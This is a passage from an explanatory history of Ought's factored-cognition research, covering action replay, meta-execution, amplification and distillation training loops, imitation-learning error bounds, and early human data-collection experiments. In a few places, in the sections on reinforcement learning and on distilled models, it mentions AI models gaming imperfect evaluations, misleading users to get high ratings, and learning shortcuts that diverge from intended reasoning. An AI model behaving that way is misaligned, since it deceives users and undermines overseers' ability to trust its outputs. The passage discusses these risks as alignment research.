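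| Function with body `$4` | Call the function with body `$5` and environment `$6`, then `$7` | The answer to "Run `$5` in environment [the function with body `$4` and environment `$2`, added to the front of `$6`], then `$7`" |
| Function with body `$4` | Stop | "The function with body `$4` and environment `$2`" |

Looking up a variable needs two more rules. A new variable name on the screen would create a new context, so the rules have to identify each variable by position, as either "the latest" in the environment or "one further back than `$5`". For the latest variable, the person replies with the first entry. Otherwise the person drops the first entry and asks what `$5` stands for in the rest.

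The term (λx.x)(λy.y) uses all five rules in the table and the lookup of the latest variable. It leaves out only the lookup of earlier variables, which the other term covers. The function λx.λy.x takes two inputs and returns the first. When the machine looks up x, the entry for y comes before the entry for x, so a person has to show once how to skip an entry.

The recordings then cover every case, because a term has one of three forms and a continuation is one of three kinds, however large the parts behind the pointers are. No later run can produce an unfamiliar screen unless a term contains a variable that none of its functions introduces. This differs from the list example because nobody ever unlocks a number or other data with infinitely many possible values.

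Elkins verified the result by reading the stored actions as code. This is better evidence than passing tests, because tests can cover only finitely many terms, while a reader can confirm that every form has a rule. Ought also counted infinite loops among the terms that Affable handled. The term (λx.x x)(λx.x x) calls itself forever, so the correct behaviour is never to return an answer.

With these two questions, Affable could in principle run any program, which is what Elkins set out to check. But Elkins was following a design that computer scientists had already worked out for a machine. The recordings only automate running a program that somebody supplies, and don't help anyone find the right program for a question.

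### Why ordinary questions keep producing new contexts

In the May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of asking why the protagonist of a book crashed the car. Nobody has a lambda term that computes the answer. People can break the question down, but then somebody has to read parts of the book, and almost every sentence they unlock creates a context that the scheduler has never seen. Moving to another book or rewording the question creates more new contexts.

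Ought's plan to cap the visible size of a workspace makes the number of possible contexts finite, but still very large. A 400-character screen using only 26 letters and a space can show about 10^572 different texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to record.

### Asking the system what to do next

Christiano's proposal of *meta-execution* offers a way to turn unfamiliar contexts into familiar ones. Instead of showing a context to a person, the system poses a new question about it to a question tree:

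"What action should we take in context `$1`?"

The pointer refers to the original context. People in the new tree decide what to do, and the system carries out their answer as an action in the original workspace. Ought writes M^H for a mechanism M that relies on a human H. Meta-execution replaces H with the mechanism itself, giving M^(M^H). People still make all the basic decisions, but each decision now contributes only a small part of an action.

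The people in the new tree can view the context behind the pointer in small pieces. In Ought's example, the original question is a request to read a book and explain why somebody did something. They can see that the question starts with one word and continues with others, then that the word starts with one letter and continues with others, and finally that the letter is "R". They look only at what they need, which keeps their actions reusable.

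Meta-execution could overcome exact replay's trouble with differently worded questions. "How long is `$1`?" and "What is the length of `$1`?" both lead to the same opening screen, so the scheduler can replay the opening action. Further down the tree, somebody has to judge that "how long" refers to length, but the scheduler can then reuse that judgment for every question that contains the phrase.

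With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 sequences of ten words, but only 10,000 screens that show a single word and 100 million that show a pair. The real number of screens would be larger, because understanding a question takes more than recognizing its words two at a time, but it could still be much smaller than the number of questions.

Ought planned a system with caching but without meta-execution, and conceded that in such a system "caching can never result in full automation of responses in new contexts". This follows from the rule for exact replay. Adding meta-execution might not achieve full automation either, because the contexts in the new trees would also have to stop being new at some point, which nobody had shown for ordinary questions.

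People can get some of the benefit without changing the system. In the talk, Stuhlmüller suggested asking "What approach should we take to problem `$1`?" and then asking for the result of applying that approach. These two steps look the same for every problem, so the scheduler could replay them. Finding a good approach is still as hard as before, and people could also ask how best to look for one.

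### What meta-execution costs

Meta-execution multiplies the work, because every action in the original tree now requires a tree of its own. Ought expected that people would have to do a large amount of this extra work for each action, over a long period, before the system could do anything alone. It gave no figure, but if choosing one action takes 50 smaller ones, multiplying 351 by 5019, which took four actions at the root, would take 200 there. If the system also used meta-execution to choose each of those 200, it would take 10,000.

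Replay would remove much of this work only once the stored actions covered most of what came up. The new trees also use the basic question-answering system to reach their decisions, so that system has to work fairly smoothly first. Ought therefore put off meta-execution and planned to improve the basic system on more practical tasks. It saw little harm in waiting, since it could add meta-execution later.

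People also can't do everything in small pieces. Christiano discusses this in *Universality and security amplification* with an example from Wei Dai. Someone who has learned to translate French may be able to use that knowledge only by translating. If no translator can see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of breaking tasks down, the system may be unable to translate French and can only recommend a dictionary.

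Christiano was prepared to accept this loss. It would leave an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and the important question is whether enough copies of this overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by working together. If so, a giant lookup table of human responses would be a sufficient basis for reasoning, much as a few rules are sufficient for the lambda calculus. The group would have to get its knowledge of French from the outside world, for instance by learning to use human experts.

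Recording even a table of that size would be a very large project. Christiano separately estimated that a person who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 years to record a billion responses. A smaller set might suffice, but Christiano thought that finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit set of basic questions that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messier set learned from humans.

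Stuhlmüller also left the matter open. In the talk, Ought asked whether a lookup table could hold the whole human policy, or whether there are so many questions in so many fields that only sophisticated machine learning would work.

### Why automating 90% of the steps is not enough

Stuhlmüller argued that even if replay handled most steps and left people the rest, it would not be enough for many of the trees Ought had in mind, because their size grows exponentially. Ought accepted such trees deliberately because they let people write down a correct but very slow method when they could not explain the fast one they use themselves. Ought never planned to run the largest trees in full.

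Take a tree in which every question leads to two subquestions and, as in Stuhlmüller's simplified account, each workspace takes one action. With n levels, the tree needs 2^n − 1 actions. The table shows what is left for people if replay handles 90%, at one minute per action and 2,000 working hours a year:

| Levels | All actions | Actions left for people | Working time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
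| 10 | 1,023 | about 100 | under 2 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 105,000 | about 1,750 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 107 million | about 900 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 110 billion | about 920,000 years |

Automating 90% of the actions divides the human work by ten, but each extra level of the tree doubles it. With the same amount of human work, the tree can therefore be just over three levels deeper if 90% of the actions are automated, and about ten levels deeper if 99.9% are.

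Full automation by replay wouldn't solve the problem either, because the scheduler would still have to go through every workspace. At a million actions per second, a tree with 60 levels would take more than 36,000 years.

Some exponential trees contain the same question many times. A reader of the talk compared memoization to dynamic programming, which solves each repeated subproblem only once. Suppose people find the meaning of a sentence by splitting it in two at every possible point and asking for the meaning of each part, down to single words. A 20-word sentence leads to 3^19 questions, or about 1.2 billion, about only 210 different phrases. If the system stores the meaning of each phrase, it can skip everything beneath a repeated question. It has to store answers rather than actions, since replaying the actions would still mean running the whole tree. The stored meanings are reliable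 only if a phrase means the same thing wherever it occurs.

Other trees have no such repetition. One of Stuhlmüller's examples updates a probability distribution by listing every possible outcome and removing those that conflict with the evidence. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion outcomes, all different, so there are no earlier answers to reuse.

Stuhlmüller concluded that automation has to replace entire subtrees. It must answer the question at the top of a subtree without running the steps below it, even when the question is new. Ought's candidate was distillation, which would have to work with far fewer examples than the tree has workspaces.

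## Training a model on the log: step imitation and distillation (2018)

A trained model returns an output for any input, so unlike replay, it doesn't need a matching screen. A question tree can supply two kinds of training data: the (context, action) pairs in the step log, and the questions paired with the tree's final answers.

For example, suppose people multiply 351 by 5019 and answer all three subquestions immediately. The run produces seven (context, action) pairs, four from the root workspace and one from each subquestion. It also produces one question-answer pair for the root as a whole, "What is 351 * 5019?" and "1761669". A model trained on the seven steps learns when to ask for a product and when to add, and it has to go through the same workspaces as the people did. A model trained on the root pair learns to go straight from the question to the answer, without training data on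 intermediate steps such as 300 × 5019.

Step imitation trains a model on the logged steps, and distillation trains it on the answers. The largest trees can't be run in full, so the model has to skip subtrees. Only distillation lets it do this, but distillation needs answers to learn from, and nobody can get them by running those trees. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using both kinds of data in a single training loop.

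### A loop with two models

The loop involves a person H and two models. X is the answering model, which distillation trains. H′ is the human predictor, which learns to imitate the steps that H takes. To answer a question Q, H asks a subquestion, gets an answer from X, asks another, and replies after a fixed number k of subquestions. This leaves a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A)

Four processes run in parallel:

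1. Draw a question, let H answer it with X's help, and store the transcript.
2. Train H′ on the transcripts to predict each of H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
3. Draw many more questions, let H′ answer them with X's help, and store only each question and its final answer.
4. Train X to give those answers directly.

The first two processes are step imitation and the last two are distillation. H takes part only in the first process. H′ only has to choose subquestions and combine answers, so Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data than a model that solves whole tasks. But H responds to X's answers, which change as X is trained, so H′ needs new transcripts throughout training.

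At first X answers at random, but H can still answer the questions that need no help, and X learns those answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. X answers subquestions without asking any of its own, so each run goes only one level down and the loop never has to run a large tree.

One of the experiments uses a permutation σ, a fixed way of rearranging up to 64 items. The task is to find where item x ends up after k rearrangements, written σ^k(x). To find σ^13(x), H asks for σ^6(x) and gets y, asks for σ^6(y) and gets z, and then looks up σ(z). X answers the first two subquestions, and the third is a lookup that always returns the correct answer. The second and third powers need only lookups, so H′ can get them right without X. Once X has learned them, H′ can handle powers up to 7, and then up to 15, 31 and 63. The full tree for σ^63(x)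 contains 63 lookups, but the trained X answers in one step.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. A slow search found better moves than the network could alone, and the network learned to predict them. The rules of those games determine who has won, but Christiano and colleagues assume no such external measure, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H divides questions and combines the results.

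### Five tasks and a scripted person

No people took part in the experiments. A hand-written program played the role of H in five tasks:

| Task | Question | How the script breaks it down | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k rearrangements? | Do half of the rearrangements, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find the values of y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
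| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first \*, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

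Christiano and colleagues compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. The loop solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, at least 400 times the largest number of calls to the script. X needed modestly more training steps than the supervised model, but H′ and X produced the answers it trained on. The loop also needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X each had to run 3 to 10 times to produce one training answer.

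The shortest-path script shows how this loop differs from replay. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the script asks that same question as a subquestion, compares the answer with a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. In Patchwork this would be an endless loop. Here, X answers the subquestion with its current best guess, and the comparison slightly improves on it. X then learns the improved answer, so its answers get better as the question is repeated.

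These results show that the loop can be stable and save a great deal of human work when good decompositions exist and are easy to predict. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can find decompositions for real questions or whether a model could learn them. They expected realistic tasks to need many more recorded decompositions, and perhaps a good language model as H′.

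X also has to be trained on the subquestions, not only on the questions users care about. In the experiments, the researchers chose the mix of questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing. For real questions, somebody would have to design this mix without knowing which subquestions people will ask.

### Earlier models trained on steps

The script gave H′ a simple and mostly consistent pattern to imitate. Researchers had already found that networks can learn a great deal from such steps. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on execution traces, or records of an algorithm's steps. In a May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller cited this work as perhaps the most notable precedent for supervising a system's thinking as well as its answers.

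At each step the network takes as input the program it is running, that program's inputs and the few scratchpad cells under its pointers. It then outputs which program to call next and whether to stop. Calling another program is much like asking a subquestion. To add 96 and 125, for example, ADD calls ADD1 to add the digits in the current column, then LSHIFT to move the pointers one column to the left.

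With 8 example traces, the network learned to sort lists of 20 numbers almost perfectly. A standard network that saw only unsorted and sorted lists needed more than 250 examples to do well. After training on 1,216 examples with lists of up to 20 numbers, the trace-trained network could sort lists of up to 60, while the standard network failed beyond 25. On longer lists, the trace-trained network moved its pointers the wrong number of times, apparently because it had trouble counting.

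Cai, Shin and Song fixed this in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) by changing only the traces. In the original traces, ADD repeats the same two calls until it runs out of columns. In the recursive traces, ADD processes one column and then calls itself on the rest. The network's internal memory resets to zero at every call, so it processes each column as if it were the first and doesn't need to track how many columns it has processed. Ought isolated its workspaces for a similar reason.

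Both versions trained on the same problems. For bubble sort, the training set had 100 traces from lists of at most 2 numbers, and for quicksort it had 4 traces from lists of 5 numbers. Cai and colleagues then tested each network on 30 random lists of each length:

| Algorithm and list length | Original traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Bubble sort, 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
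| Bubble sort, 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 70 | 0% | 100% |

Making the program only partly recursive was not enough. When Cai and colleagues made just one of bubble sort's three loops recursive, accuracy was 23% on lists of 3 numbers and zero on lists of 8. How someone divides the work into steps can therefore matter more than how many examples a model is trained on.

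Recursion also made it possible to prove that the network would work on inputs of any length. Each call takes a limited number of steps and depends on only a few cells, so only a finite number of situations can arise within it. Cai and colleagues ran the network on problems that covered all of these situations and compared every step with the correct program's. The trained networks passed for addition, quicksort, a variant of bubble sort and topological sort, which puts items in an order that respects their dependencies. Elkins had checked Affable's stored actions for every form of lambda term in much the same way, but could also read the rules directly, which is not possible with a trained network.

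This is good evidence that a model can learn general rules from a small step log, but a correct program had generated every trace, and the possible situations were few enough to list. Cai and colleagues noted that the proof would not be feasible even for tasks involving handwritten digits or speech. Full traces are also hard to obtain. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) replaced them with tests of whether each program had finished correctly, but many of the questions Ought cared about have no such test.

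### How small errors add up

People are harder to predict than sorting programs, so a model trained on their steps will sometimes choose the wrong action. Suppose it does so in 1% of steps, independently each time. The chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so almost two thirds of the runs contain at least one mistake. To get 99% of the runs right, the model would need an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

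This calculation assumes that the model is just as accurate after a mistake as before it, which is often too optimistic. Suppose the model splits 351 × 5019 into 350 × 5019 and 2 × 5019. Its workspace now contains a split that no sensible person would have made, so the log has few examples of what to do next. A model that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 37 mistakes per 100-step run on average, compared with one for a model that recovers immediately each time.

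Researchers had studied this problem in robotics, where training a model on an expert's recorded actions is called behavioural cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. Let ε be the model's error rate in situations that the expert's own runs reach, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of a run, where each step costs at most 1. Then

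J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because each step is a chance to make a mistake, and another because one mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra loss is 100, which is the most a run can have. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Applied to a question tree, it would work like this:

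1. Train a model on the people's recorded steps.
2. Let the model run, and collect the contexts it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask people what they would do in each of those contexts.
4. Add their actions to the log, retrain the model, and repeat from step 2.

The model then learns how to recover from its mistakes. After enough rounds, and apart from a constant, the bound becomes

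J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the contexts the model itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 1, the extra loss in the example falls from 100 to 1. But if even the expert can't repair the mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Both kinds of mistake occur in a question tree. A pointless subquestion wastes some of the budget, but whoever acts next can ignore it. A wrong reply is more serious because it closes the workspace, and the person who asked may pass it on without looking at it.

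Christiano and colleagues' loop has part of this protection. H works with real answers from the current X, including wrong ones, so H′ can learn from how H deals with them. But H chooses all the subquestions in these transcripts, so they contain no examples of what to do after H′ produces a bad one.

DAgger has remained in use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method. Theorists have since become more optimistic about doing without it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. The classical analysis estimates the error rate per step and then multiplies by T². Foster and colleagues compared whole runs instead. With n recorded runs and a set of |Π| possible policies, the extra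 cost is at most proportional to:

| Analysis | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Classical | T² · log\|Π\| / n |
| Foster and colleagues | T · log\|Π\| / n |

Under this bound, runs of 100 steps need a hundredth as many recordings for the same guarantee. If the total penalty for a run is capped regardless of its length, the bound does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, correcting the model interactively can't improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse, which is consistent with the theory.

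The improved bound requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, a model that applies one policy at every step, and a set of possible policies that includes the expert's. Ought's idealised H fits the first requirement well, but real people don't, since two of them may split 351 differently. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues found that the T² dependence is unavoidable in general but disappears under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

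A person may also rely on knowledge that the log doesn't contain, and the model may then be unable to represent what the person does. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), the logarithmic loss can prevent errors from growing if the model can represent the expert, but it fails in some simple cases where the model can't.

Question trees have one advantage over robots, because their actions are words and commands instead of continuous movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps even in a stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as less severe when situations and actions are discrete.

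Distillation replaces the long chain of steps with a single answer, but errors can still accumulate during training. Suppose every answer depends on two subanswers from the level below, and each answer has a 1% chance of introducing a new error. After five levels, the result depends on 31 answers. If any error makes the final answer wrong, the share of correct results is 0.99^31, or about 73%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, in which H′ with X's help was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was at the level below. They made the tasks harder only when X could predict at least 85% of the training answers, and X could keep improving on the easy questions while it learned the hard ones.

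### When to hand a step back to a person

Unlike exact replay, a trained model will choose an action even on a screen that resembles nothing in the log. In the May talk, Stuhlmüller therefore argued that a model imitating people's steps has to determine whether it can predict them in a given context, and abstain if it can't. The model must very rarely fail to abstain when it should, because even a low rate of such mistakes could lead to a series of inappropriate actions.

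Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* called for models that can tell which of their predictions are reliable, even in situations unlike their training data. Such a model can't always find the best action in a new situation, but it can recognise that the situation is new and be cautious, for example by asking a person or doing something known to be safe everywhere. In a question tree, it isn't obvious what a safe action would be, since even replying "I can't answer that question" can cause problems later.

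How much abstaining helps depends on how well the model judges its own uncertainty. Consider again a model that makes one mistake per 100 steps on average. Suppose it hands the 5 steps it is least sure of to a person, who gets them right:

| What the model hands back | Chance of a run without errors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| 5 steps chosen at random | 38% |
| 5 steps that contain 80% of its mistakes | 82% |

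The person does the same amount of work in the last two rows. Almost all of the benefit comes from choosing the right steps to send back to people, so a model with poorly calibrated confidence would gain very little. The steps sent back also add pairs to the log from contexts that the model reaches and has low confidence in. These pairs resemble the data DAgger collects, except that the model's confidence determines which cases people handle, so they will not include cases where the model is confident but wrong.

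In 2018 nobody had a model that could do this for open-ended questions. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 25,000 human judgments, collected partly to test for such calibration, but concludes that the dataset is unlikely to be a good test. In very large trees, a model that abstains on some steps would also still leave too many for people to do, just as replaying 90% of the steps would.

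The scripted H in the experiments abstained by returning a question mark whenever the answers from X were inconsistent or inconclusive. In the shortest-path task, for instance, it checked whether the supposed first point was next to x. X could learn to return a question mark too. But nobody handled the questions that failed, and the check could catch only errors that led to a contradiction.

A vote among several workers can catch other mistakes. Ought found in 2019 that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or chose the wrong answer by accident, so it began giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. If three voters each make independent errors 1% of the time, the majority is wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. Voting would probably help less with several models trained on the same log, since they are likely to share many mistakes.

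### Stuhlmüller's corrections to the talk

Stuhlmüller later listed several things to change about the talk. The most important was that it had mixed up three ideas when it contrasted supervising a system's thinking with supervising its results.

One idea is to train an agent that works in a readable workspace and takes steps that an expert would approve of, perhaps after getting help to judge them. This differs slightly from step imitation, which trains a model to do what a person would have done, because the agent may take a step that nobody would have thought of, as long as the expert endorses it.

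A model can also be trained by distillation, which copies only the tree's answers. Stuhlmüller pointed out that a model can't imitate the steps of the full tree directly, because the tree would probably be exponentially large and so has to stay implicit. In the training loop by Christiano and colleagues, H′ does imitate steps, but only at a single level, and the finished X doesn't use those steps.

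The last is transparency, which means checking that the distilled model does what the tree demonstrated, perhaps by examining the network's internals.

Ought argues that a bad outcome would have to arise through a series of endorsed steps. This argument applies to an agent that works openly in a workspace, but not to a distilled model, which has no visible steps to endorse. A distilled model therefore also needs some form of transparency. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a proposal that combines distillation with transparency. A model learns to imitate a person who has access to that same model, and the person uses the model's help to inspect it whenever the training target changes.

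Stuhlmüller also said that a new version of the talk would describe distillation in terms of reinforcement learning (training a model to earn a high reward) instead of imitation. Imitation is easier to explain, but reinforcement learning is probably necessary to keep up with other AI systems. Christiano and colleagues similarly suspected that in many important applications, the person and the helper models would give X a reward to maximise instead of answers to copy.

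Imitation also has a problem when the model can't copy the tree exactly. Suppose the tree produces a careful two-page answer, and the model can match either its wording or its conclusion, but not both. The model can't learn from the example answer which of these failures is worse. Ought gave this as one reason for moving in 2019 from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of answers. An evaluation gives the model a measure of better and worse. Stuhlmüller said the corresponding distillation step changed from imitation to reinforcement learning.

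Reinforcement learning makes it harder to preserve what people meant, because it rewards any answer that scores well, including answers that exploit mistakes in the evaluation. Training a model to copy answers creates little pressure to produce anything the tree wouldn't. Christiano and colleagues had themselves warned that optimising hard for an imperfect measure can cause harmful behaviour, such as misleading users to get high ratings. The evaluation would have to remain reliable even when a capable model is trained to maximise its score.

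Stuhlmüller also called the simple examples in the talk "a bit of a sleight of hand". They show people breaking down a particular problem, such as an estimate. To go far beyond what the person in charge could do alone, people would have to specify general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right.

### Why break a question down if the model sees only the answers?

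A reader of the talk objected that the plan relies on the kind of training it was supposed to avoid. People write down their reasoning in small steps because it is hard to teach a model to reason well from questions and answers alone. But because some trees are too large to run, the plan is to train a model on their questions and answers. The reader added that if the training data contain only root questions and answers, a small group of experts could produce them more efficiently by talking and thinking in the usual way.

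Christiano and colleagues mainly had in mind breaking down questions that are too difficult for anyone to answer, such as which of two designs for a city's transport system is better. Copying expert judgment may give poor results, and waiting to see which design works better takes about ten years per example. A person could instead divide the comparison into costs, usefulness and risks, let copies of the model examine each part, and decide how to weigh the results. The answer only has to be somewhat better than what one copy of the model would give alone, because the model can then learn from it and the process can repeat.

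Breaking questions down is useful even when experts can answer them, because a distilled model may need millions of answers and experts can't write that many. In the experiments, between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the script were enough for H′ to generate all the training answers for X. Stuhlmüller made the same point about people, saying that when experts break down a problem, they in effect specify an algorithm that a computer can then apply to very large datasets. Small, narrow steps are also easier to learn than whole discussions between experts, which should help H′ even though X never sees the steps.

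A person can also inspect more of the loop than the objection suggests. X learns from questions at every level, not only from the root question of one enormous tree, and H′ reaches each answer through a few subquestions that a person could read. If an answer looks wrong, the person can see whether H′ asked the wrong subquestions, combined the answers badly or received a wrong answer from X. Experts who submitted only their conclusions would leave no such record. The record goes only one level down, though, because X's answers have no recorded steps.

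None of this guarantees that X reasons as people did. Christiano and colleagues thought it useful that X could reason differently, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its pieces separately. But a model that has learned what the people were aiming for and one that has learned a shortcut could give the same answers throughout training and still behave differently on a new question. The recorded steps can improve the training answers, but they don't reveal which of the two models training has produced.

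## Gathering records from people and the first models trained on them (2018–2021)

In the 2018 experiments on amplification and distillation, a script took the person's place and answered up to 24,000 calls per task, always by the same rules. People are slower, make mistakes and change their methods as they learn, which makes logs of their steps more expensive to collect and harder to learn from. Between 2018 and 2021, first Ought and then OpenAI collected records from people and trained models on human demonstrations.

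### Predicting slow judgments

Ought began with simpler records, which contained people's answers but not their steps. In a project called Predicting Slow Judgments, it worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to predict what a person would answer after careful thought. A model that takes a person's place has to predict these answers well and recognize when to leave a question to a person. The main obstacle was the time needed to collect data, since Ought estimated that a single careful judgment could take five hours. It therefore planned to collect many quick guesses and only a few slow judgments, from which a model could learn when a quick guess is a good substitute.

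Evans and colleagues gave volunteers two kinds of question. In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Each person entered a probability three times. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

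619 people made 18,577 judgments on Fermi questions, and 594 people made 7,974 on political statements. In an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, the researchers found it hard to design a payment that discouraged people both from always answering 50% and from looking up the answers.

To test the plan, the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the algorithms during training. At the heaviest setting, about 3% remained. They then measured the mean squared error between each prediction and the slow judgment that the person had actually made:

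| Method | Politifact, all slow judgments | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural network that compares people and questions | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Singular value decomposition, a standard method for recommending films or songs | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Linear regression on everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |

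With all the data, the regression had 29% less error than constant guessing on Fermi questions, but only 10% less on political statements. It used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person. It could therefore estimate a person's judgment from other people's answers to the same question. It could not do so for a question nobody had answered before, and question trees most need a trained model in such new contexts.

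Evans and colleagues put much of the blame on the dataset. Slow judgments improved on fast ones less than they had hoped, so there was little change to predict. Many people answered only a few questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally accurate. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also couldn't learn to recognise a hard question from its wording. Ought reported that two team members who tried to predict the slow judgments by hand did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the algorithms weren't missing any obvious patterns.

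The project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time alone, for what Ought called "relatively little scientific gain". The error scores also did not answer the original question, because they measure how close the predictions were on average, not whether a model can identify which ones are reliable. Ought still thought the problem was important, but decided to wait until it could use data from its question trees, because results on political fact-checking might not apply to those trees.

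Evans and colleagues suggested that future work could record the individual steps of people's deliberation, for example by having them write out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. Ought's main project was already based on this idea. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn thinking into training data was to record the explicit actions people take in narrow contexts.

### Reading comprehension in Mosaic

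In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions. In each session, 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations built question trees together in Mosaic. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

One person working alone answers such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. Groups using a question tree took at least 1 to 2 hours and finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time.

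The sessions used about 50 hours of participants' time. That is enough for 2,000 workspace visits of the full 90 seconds each, but participants spent part of it discussing strategy. The script in the amplification experiments had needed at least 6,000 calls for each task, even though those tasks were far more regular than reading comprehension.

The short time limit made people frantic, and Ought suspected that it made the questions unnecessarily hard. Ought came to favour limiting the text that can enter and leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. This still forces people to break questions down, but without a time limit they can do more thinking between recorded actions that the log doesn't capture.

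Ought also dropped some early rules, such as the one against opening too many pointers, to make it easier to take part. This makes the records less useful for replay, because actions are harder to reuse when the screen shows details they didn't depend on.

Participants improved with practice, so Ought wanted a fairly permanent group. Participants collected strategies in a shared document, talked in a chat during the sessions and proposed norms, for example on whether to use up a time budget or return the part they couldn't use well. Practised participants probably write better subquestions, but someone who sees the same context in the first week and the seventh may act differently because of a conversation that isn't in any workspace. A log that pools all seven sessions would then contain the actions of several versions of H.

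To save time, Ought added *oracles*, users with unlimited budgets and full background information. They directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. An oracle's reply would be a poor example for step imitation, because it may depend on a passage that the workspace doesn't show. Anyone training a model on the log would have to mark these replies or leave them out.

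Stuhlmüller found breaking down questions "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. He also acknowledged elsewhere that Ought's early experiments used people who knew the research background, so the participants were unusually well prepared.

Mosaic had no automation, so people had to take every step themselves. The records were also too coarse for Ought, which expected that participants would have to take much finer steps, more like algorithms for reasoning with concepts, to produce training data.

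### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's other app, Relay, did not use a tree. Participants passed a single workspace from one to the next, as in the procedure from Ought's taxonomy where each worker passes on a partial answer and some notes. Ben Goldhaber built the app and tried it on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. Each participant had 10 minutes, a shared document and a programming environment in the browser.

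In total, 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems. They solved 4 of them. Lack of time explains only some of the failures, because 25 of the problems received at least five attempts. It is hard to say how many of the failures came from dividing up the work, because participants differed greatly in skill and some couldn't have solved these problems even working alone.

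The experiments revealed some difficulties of working in turns. Newcomers tended to push for as much progress as possible instead of leaving things in good order for the next person, and usually took several attempts to learn otherwise. People also couldn't trust code they had inherited from strangers, and some of it contained bugs.

Participants seemed to do better when they spent part of their turn restating the problem more simply, wrote tests for parts of the program, or kept a task list that marked good next steps. These habits also improve the records, because they put information in the workspace that the next person or model would otherwise have to guess.

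A Relay record would be hard to learn from. Each turn is 10 minutes of free editing, whereas a step in Patchwork is a single command. Most of the problems also ended without a solution, so a model that imitated every turn would often be copying failed attempts. Somebody would have to judge which turns were helpful, because the record of edits doesn't include that judgment.

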